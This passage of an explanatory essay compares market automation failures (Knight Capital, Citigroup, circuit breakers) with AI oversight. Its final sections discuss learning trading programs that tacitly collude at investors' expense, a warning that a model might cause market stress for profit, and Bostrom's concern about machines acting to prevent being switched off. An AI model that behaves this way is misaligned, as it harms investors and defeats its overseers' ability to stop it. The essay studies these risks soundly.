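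New limits for the whole market took effect at the same time. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 per cent. Neither of these halts applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The index was down by about 8.6 per cent at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the 7 per cent limit would have stopped trading, but only near the end of the fall.

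### 24 August 2015 and after

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off heavy selling before the American market opened. That morning the exchanges halted trading in 471 securities a total of 1,278 times. Prices did not collapse to a cent on the scale of 2010, but many ETFs fell much further than the shares they held. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly dropped by about a quarter, while the index fell by little more than 5 per cent.

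The halts were partly responsible. Dealers keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other, and they could not do this confidently while many New York shares had not yet opened and others were halted. The bands could also block a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopened after a halt at $80. Even with a band of 10 per cent, double the usual width because the market had just opened, its price could rise only to $88. If buyers were bidding $88 and nobody would sell, another five-minute halt began, even though the price was recovering.

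The exchanges changed the reopening procedure in 2017. Other markets must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share. If the auction cannot match enough orders within its price limits, the listing exchange extends it by five minutes and widens the limits, so the first price is more likely to be sensible.

The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. An industry group set up by the exchanges concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and found little sign of a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell because they expect a halt. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, but the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody could observe the same days without halts.

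The bands depend on software and correct data. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that distributes them led to trading halts in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive class of shares, which had closed at more than $600,000, appeared to trade at $185.10, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

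## Knight Capital in 2012 and the automation of oversight

Trading halts don't stop a firm from sending orders by mistake. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody at Knight had intended these trades, whereas the fund group's program in the Flash Crash had traded as instructed.

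Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, for itself and its customers. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### Old code on one server

One of Knight's programs, SMARS, received orders from the firm's other systems, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. Traders call the original order the parent and the smaller ones its children. A program like this has to count the shares it has already traded so that it stops sending child orders once the parent is filled.

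Until 2003 Knight used a function in SMARS called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had bought for each order. If a customer wanted 300 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, it added 100 to the total after each purchase and stopped at 300. Knight left the code on its servers after it stopped using the function. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. It didn't, but this was harmless as long as nothing activated it.

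In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading programme for small investors' orders. Knight's code for the programme was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server had the old code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

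When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a count showing when the parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. Power Peg had lost its feedback, as Sperry's stabiliser would have if somebody had cut its link to the gyroscope.

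| | Total | Average for each customer order |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders that reached the faulty code | 212 | – |
| Trades | Over 4 million | About 19,000 |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million | About 1.9 million |

By the end, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. In 37 of these companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight had probably driven many prices against itself, and it then had to get out of the positions.

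### What the staff could see

The first signs came an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders meant for early trading ran into the same fault, and one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails about it, roughly one a minute. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

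The SEC regarded the emails as a missed chance to fix the fault before any harm was done. The chance is easier to see in hindsight, since a message that a function was disabled might not have looked urgent when nobody had used the function for nine years. The more serious failure came after 9:30, when staff searched for the cause without using the emails that identified it.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong. Large holdings were building up in an account where Knight kept, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The screen gave no automatic alerts and could not stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong. Because the account held trades from several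 sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

They also had very little time. The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. This is a rough guide, because the losses did not build up evenly and Knight only knew the final figure after disposing of the shares. But at that rate, a supervisor who spent two minutes making sure the problem was real and five more looking for its cause would have cost the firm over $70 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second.

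Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. It relied mainly on its technicians to find the problem while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was natural to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on its first morning. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, those servers started running Power Peg too.

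The unread emails fit Bainbridge's worry about vigilance, but the events after the market opened better fit her point about faster decision-makers. Knight's staff saw the trouble quickly but tried to understand it before they stopped it. The program handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, and they may also have hesitated to shut it down over what could have been a small fault. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit.

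Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million to keep Knight in business. It merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, the following July.

### The rule Knight already had to follow

American law had required automatic checks for more than a year before the failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The first parts took effect in July 2011 and the rest by the end of that November. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. The controls have to cover the broker's own trading as well as its customers' and must be reasonably designed to stop

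- orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set limits, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The firm must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had controls on the systems that fed orders into SMARS, but not enough on the orders that came out. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault. SMARS had a price check, which stopped it from paying much more or accepting much less than the market price at the time the parent order arrived. But this check didn't apply to parent orders that arrived before the opening auction, which included all 212 of these.

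An automatic capital limit would have worked even if nobody had understood the fault. With a hypothetical limit of $100 million, the unwanted positions would have reached it in about 40 seconds at the average pace. If the losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule. Its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover the effects of a malfunction in SMARS itself. That October, another desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC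 accepted that this was a drafting error.

The rule therefore required automated checks but left the firm to judge whether they were complete. Boeing was in a similar position when it rated the hazard from MCAS. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, which was about as much as the firm had lost, on average, every 70 seconds during the failure.

### Testing, alerts and kill switches in Europe

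The European Union's rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more detailed. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how national regulators should apply the EU rules. The table lists some of the requirements next to the failures at Knight.

| Failure at Knight | European requirement |
|---|---|
| Nobody retested Power Peg after moving the count | The firm must test an algorithm again after any material change |
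| The program repeated the same action thousands of times | A "throttle" must switch an algorithm off after a set number of repeats, until a designated person switches it on again |
| The monitoring screen gave no alerts | The trader and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| The staff had no procedure for disconnecting | The firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once |

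Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. Their systems must be able to handle twice the busiest trading of the previous six months.

These requirements do not all offer the same protection. An alert could take up to five seconds. At Knight's average rate, the program would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, and a person would still have had to read the alert and act on it. The throttle works without anyone noticing a problem. A kill switch leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold, so Knight would still have had to sell its unwanted shares, though far fewer if someone had acted early.

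ESMA's briefing covers Knight's fault almost exactly. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Limits on individual child orders are not enough, because each order can look ordinary on its own. At Knight the average trade was for only about 100 shares. The briefing is not binding, but regulators can use it when they inspect a firm.

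ESMA also counts a trade as algorithmic, and therefore subject to these rules, if a program chose the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader had to authorise the order before it went out.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 showed how little protection such an approval can give. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit cost thousands of dollars, so the order came to $444 billion.

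Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which stopped an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could dismiss. The account below comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The events took place on a public holiday in Britain, when the team that usually monitored the desk's algorithms was short of staff because of planned leave.

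| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The monitoring team hands its work to colleagues who mainly watch clients' orders |
| 8:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which the first 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides all the soft blocks, while hard blocks stop $248 billion of the order |
| Soon after | A second pop-up gives the total of what is left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK". Further checks block seven share orders, and $189 billion goes to an execution algorithm |
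| Within five minutes of the first trades | An index of European shares outside Britain is just over 4 per cent below its previous close |
| 9:10 | The trader cancels the order, after selling $1.4 billion of shares |
| 9:31 | Another monitoring team emails the covering team about the alerts. It gets no reply and tries again four hours later |

The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. The loss would have been far larger without the automatic controls, which blocked $255 billion of orders at the start and suspended another $163 billion during trading, together about 94 per cent of the total. The execution algorithm also limited the loss, because it was spreading the sales over the whole day.

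The soft blocks achieved almost nothing. Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take about 24 minutes, longer than the time from the start of the incident to the cancellation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could easily click through the warnings. The second pop-up is harder to excuse because it gave a single figure, more than 3,000 times the amount the trader meant to sell.

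A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, but the basket was spread across 349 companies at an average of about $1.3 billion each, so the limit let much of the order through. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. In response to volatile markets at the start of the Covid pandemic, Citigroup had also loosened the control that suspended orders during trading, and it had not properly reviewed the setting since.

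The monitoring teams were no more effective than the pop-ups. The covering team received 284 alerts and passed on none of them, while the other team received only eight because its system had filtered out the rest. The trader eventually found the mistake.

Citigroup had reason to know about these weaknesses. In May 2018 a London desk was supposed to buy and sell the same shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but they did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The firm therefore bought two million shares without selling any and lost $2.7 million. The desk's monitoring system listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls.

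The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024, after 30 per cent discounts for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

More recent reviews suggest that most firms now have the basic controls. The British regulator FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many had placed these controls on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm.

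The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. At some firms, the compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Others had not clearly decided who was responsible for a control or, as at Knight, had no written procedures for testing or installing new algorithms. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulations. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, disclosed that the regulator had asked two of the firms for formal assurances that they would improve.

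The favourable finding covers only ten firms, and the FCA did not publish the standard it used for "adequate". These firms also depend on their algorithms for income and bear the losses themselves. The FCA was not examining banks like Citigroup, where trading desks in different cities can have different controls.

ESMA's conclusions were less favourable. The sudden fall in Nordic share prices on the morning of Citigroup's mistake prompted ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had controls, but that the firms' practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

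The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, covered the market access rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, reports that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits or had failed to document why their limits were reasonable. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that FINRA expects firms to record any changes they make to a limit during the day. None of these reviews measured how often the controls had stopped a serious error, so they are better evidence of whether firms have controls than of how well the controls work.

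### What the rules leave to people

The most important judgement is where to set the limits. European rules require a maximum order value, for example, but each firm chooses its own figure. If a firm's largest normal order is $20 million, a limit of $21 million will sometimes block a legitimate trade, while a limit of $2 billion will block hardly anything. The designers of Auto GCAS faced a similar choice between acting too early and acting too late. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered, but one that never is might be well set or far too loose.

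A firm has to test an algorithm again after a material change, so someone also has to decide which changes are material. ESMA's definition covers any modification that may alter how the algorithm behaves. Moving the count in Knight's program would qualify only if the programmers had realised that Power Peg still depended on it.

Traders can still override soft blocks. ESMA recommends making this harder, for instance by requiring them to retype the order, and alerting monitoring staff to repeated warnings. It does not think a trader or the head of a trading desk should be able to override a hard block. If the firm still wants to send the order, risk and compliance staff have to be involved in any change to the limit. This gives the decision to people with less reason to hurry, but they need to know enough about the trade to judge it, which some of the compliance staff in the FCA's review might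 have found difficult.

The rules don't specify when to use the kill switch either. A firm can respond to an alert by cancelling one order, stopping one algorithm or withdrawing from the market, and its staff may have to choose before they know what is wrong. After a throttle switches off an algorithm, a person still has to decide whether it is safe to restart it. That decision can be as difficult as diagnosing a running program, but the algorithm is no longer adding to the firm's losses in the meantime.

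## AI in cockpits and markets, and what the two histories are cited to show

People wrote every rule that MCAS and Knight Capital's faulty program followed. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from data or by trial and error, so even its designers may not be able to explain a particular output. By late 2026, some trading firms relied on such systems every day, while most of those intended for airliners were still in research or certification.

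### Learning systems in the cockpit

EASA, the European regulator, ranks AI systems by how they share the work with a person.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not use it directly |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes decisions or acts automatically | Oversees it |
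| 3: advanced automation | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Level 2 amounts to supervisory control of a machine-learning system. At Level 3, EASA expects that the human operator may be somewhere else, or that there may be none.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2, and EASA has so far dealt with Level 3 only in draft guidance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the rules as a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation.

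Manufacturers can seek approval before the rules are final, because EASA already applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. Other work is at an earlier stage. At an EASA conference on AI, Boeing presented research on a system that taxis an aircraft automatically, and Lufthansa described a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, but neither system would fly the aircraft. EASA has also postponed a decision until 2030 on whether to let one pilot fly alone during cruise.

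Certification is difficult partly because a learned system can fail while all its parts are working. The designers of automatic landing could estimate how often a channel would break down and add another. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling television static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Three copies of such a network would probably all make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them would not correct it.

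### Learning systems in markets

Surveys of finance show that AI is common but seldom operates without human involvement. In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75 per cent of the British financial firms they surveyed used some form of AI. About 55 per cent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey included insurers and banks as well as trading firms, and the figures have probably risen since.

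Some trading firms use machine learning to forecast prices. XTX Markets, a London market maker, says it does this for more than 50,000 instruments. Other firms use machine learning to execute orders. In 2020 the Royal Bank of Canada introduced an execution algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that bring the best results. The client still chose the shares, and the program learned when to buy them.

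The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19 per cent in 2017 to more than half each year since 2020. Patents indicate interest more than use. The IMF also found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. Few funds traded this way, but if many did, they might all sell at once in a crisis.

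The more alarming possibilities remain forecasts. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions, and that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

### Traders that learn not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to test a related worry. They started from a standard economic model in which a few speculators know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. The more they buy, the more the price rises towards that value, which reduces their profit. The researchers then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

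In a made-up example, two speculators both know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1.

| | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 |
| They both hold back | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |
| One holds back and the other buys 3,750 | 2,500 and 3,750 | $6.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

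Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Holding back also leaves the price further from the share's true value, at the expense of the investors who trade with them.

The programs in the simulation learned to limit their trading, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to limit it. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, which occurred when there was little random trading, the programs could detect from the price that somebody had bought too much, and they responded by trading aggressively. In the example, cheating gains $1,563 once, but two rounds of full competition afterwards cost the cheater $2,778.

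In other conditions, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action and moves it part of the way towards each new result. Suppose small and large orders both score 100, although large ones would earn slightly more on average. Random trading then turns one large order into a loss of 200. If the program moves the score a tenth of the way, it falls to

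100 + 0.1 × (−200 − 100) = 70.

The program now places mostly small orders and seldom tries a large one again, so it doesn't correct the low score that bad luck gave large orders. A lucky result does less lasting harm, because the program repeats the action and soon corrects the score. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning bias".

The study shows that simple learning programs can reach this outcome, but not that any have done so in a real market. It examines the programs after their learning has settled, as Yang (2025) noted when discussing the paper at a workshop. In a real market, new competitors arrive and conditions change, perhaps before any learning settles. Real firms also use more complicated programs, and their staff might notice that larger orders would be profitable.

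Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The lack of an agreement matters a great deal in law, since competition authorities usually have to prove one, but it matters less to the investors, who get the same bad price either way. The usual trading controls would not help them, because each order would be an ordinary size.

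### AI that advises and AI that acts

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity concerned with the dangers of highly intelligent AI. He argued that it had neglected a safer option, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work as a tool, because a programmer could replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain.

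Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on how to make agents safe, so the sensible response was to use security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator describes how tools turn into agents in ordinary office computing. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

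The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the competitive argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), using high-frequency trading as an example. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. If approval takes half the time, the process can at most double in speed. Gwern adds that Knight Capital's losses were unsurprising, since a high-frequency firm could not stay profitable with many people approving its decisions.

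The record of high-frequency trading strongly supports this. People react thousands of times too slowly to win the speed races in London. If a person had to approve each trade, h would be above 0.999, and a faster computer would be almost worthless.

Knight is a weaker example because the firm could have kept its speed and still capped its losses with an automatic capital limit, which American law arguably already required. A firm can therefore remove people from individual decisions and still restrict what the program may do. If every firm must have the same checks, none gains an advantage by dropping them.

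The New York Stock Exchange also complicates the argument. Its members resisted computer matching for decades and accepted it only when the SEC changed the rules. Gwern lists regulation as something that may slow the adoption of agents, but in this case it sped up automation.

Airliners fit the prediction less well. Gwern argues that human error now causes most airline accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. But a count of accidents leaves out the flights that pilots saved, such as the Lion Air flight on which the crew switched off the trim motor the day before the first 737 MAX crash. Pilots also take over in the situations that the automation cannot handle, which are the most likely to end badly. No airline flies passengers without pilots, so there is no accident rate for pilotless airliners to compare with.

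Certification is the main reason cockpits still have two pilots. When American regulators accepted in the 1980s that two pilots were enough, airlines dropped the flight engineer. They have kept the second pilot because nobody has shown EASA that flying with one at the controls would be as safe. Liability probably adds to the caution, since a manufacturer that replaced the pilot would have nobody else to share the blame for a bad decision. But its effect is harder to see in the record, and a French court convicted both Airbus and Air France over Flight 447 even though the pilots had made mistakes.

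Airliners do not prove, however, that regulation can hold back strong competition, because airlines are under less competitive pressure to replace people than trading firms are. A trading firm that waits for a person loses every trade that depends on speed, whereas keeping two pilots only adds some salaries, which an airline's rivals also pay. The researchers who studied the cruise proposal for EASA doubted that it would save airlines much money.

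Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from. Neither history tests this claim, since the autopilots and most of the trading programs they cover followed fixed rules and did not learn from what they did.

AI companies have nonetheless been building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do so because it makes business sense and their users want agents.

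### The Flash Crash as a warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the 2010 crash to introduce some themes of his book on machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, draws three lessons from it:

- simple programs can produce complicated and unexpected effects when they interact
- a program will go on following a sensible-looking instruction after the assumption behind it has become false
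- some failures happen too fast for people, so the safeguards have to be automatic and in place beforehand.

The evidence supports the point about interaction, though nobody has measured how much it contributed to the crash. Bostrom also says high-frequency firms began to withdraw as prices fell, but this can't be confirmed or ruled out from the trading records.

Bostrom's point about instructions concerns the fund group's sell program, which treated high trading volume as a sign of plenty of buyers. He calls this assumption normally sound. The instruction was less sensible than that suggests, since the same group had used more careful methods for an earlier sale.

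The case for automatic safeguards is the best supported. No person could have recognised the problem and stopped the market as quickly as Chicago's computer did. But a safeguard that works in one place can do harm elsewhere, as when the trading halts of August 2015 delayed the recovery of some exchange-traded funds.

### Scharre's comparison with weapons

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared civilian automation with weapons that choose their own targets. He distinguishes three arrangements: a person "in the loop" approves each action, a person "on the loop" supervises the system, and a person "out of the loop" cannot intervene in time.

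He measures the danger by how much damage a faulty machine can do before somebody corrects it. That damage depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the machine works and how long it takes to correct. A fault in one weapon is also likely to exist in every copy, so a whole fleet could fail together.

Knight Capital fits this account well. Its staff were on the loop in principle, but the program did enormous damage before they stopped it. According to a review by AI and Faith, Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, used the case to illustrate the risk of a system in which people cannot intervene. That overstates the problem, since Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time but had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The review also wrongly says the company went bankrupt.

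Scharre calls human approval a natural fail-safe, provided that the person has enough information to make a judgment and actually makes one. That condition can be hard to meet. Citigroup's trader could have stopped the mistaken order in 2022, but clicked through the warnings.

He uses Air France 447 to argue that complexity can hide a machine's behaviour from its operators, and thinks the pilots would probably have understood a simpler aircraft more easily. The confusing cockpit displays support his argument, but a simpler aircraft would not have made up for the co-pilots' lack of practice at that altitude. By Airbus's figures, simpler airliners also had more fatal loss-of-control accidents.

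Scharre's most important comparison, made in Foreign Policy (2018), is that regulators managed the risk of flash crashes with circuit breakers, but battlefields have none, so automated forces might set off a "flash war". The market record suggests that the difference is even larger. A circuit breaker works because traders have to use exchanges that can all stop together. When the New York exchange slowed its own trading during the 2010 flash crash, orders went elsewhere. Opposing armies have no shared mechanism for stopping, so each would have to trust the other to stop. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterward, which is impossible with a missile strike.

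### Where the comparisons break down

Autopilots and trading programs do narrow jobs. The designers of an automatic landing system knew the speeds, heights and winds it would meet. An AI system that can write software, answer legal questions and send emails has no comparable list of conditions for its designers to test it against.

Engineers also had a long time to test some of these systems. Automatic landing and Auto GCAS each went through well over a thousand trials before entering service. An AI company that releases a new model every few months cannot collect a record like that for each one. Trading programs are closer to AI in this respect. Knight, for example, began using its new code within days of installing it.

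It was also usually clear when a machine had failed, because a simple automatic check could detect that an aircraft was off the centreline or an account was over its limit. But bad advice from an AI may look much like good advice, and the harm may appear years later. The success of price bands and capital limits is therefore a poor guide to how well AI can be controlled.

Some differences suggest that the histories are too pessimistic a guide to AI. A pilot may have seconds to take over, but someone who has asked an AI system for a report can take a week to check it. Scharre points out that a more capable system can also handle a wider range of situations, whereas older automation fails in situations its designers did not foresee. He adds that the extra complexity makes it harder to predict when the system will fail.

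Bostrom warned against relying too heavily on the comparison. He called his account of the Flash Crash a digression because the programs were not particularly intelligent and posed a fundamentally different threat from the one in his book. He was concerned with machines that could work out that people might try to stop them and act to prevent it. Knight's program did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, and the histories of autopilots and automated trading include no test of a kill switch against a machine that would.
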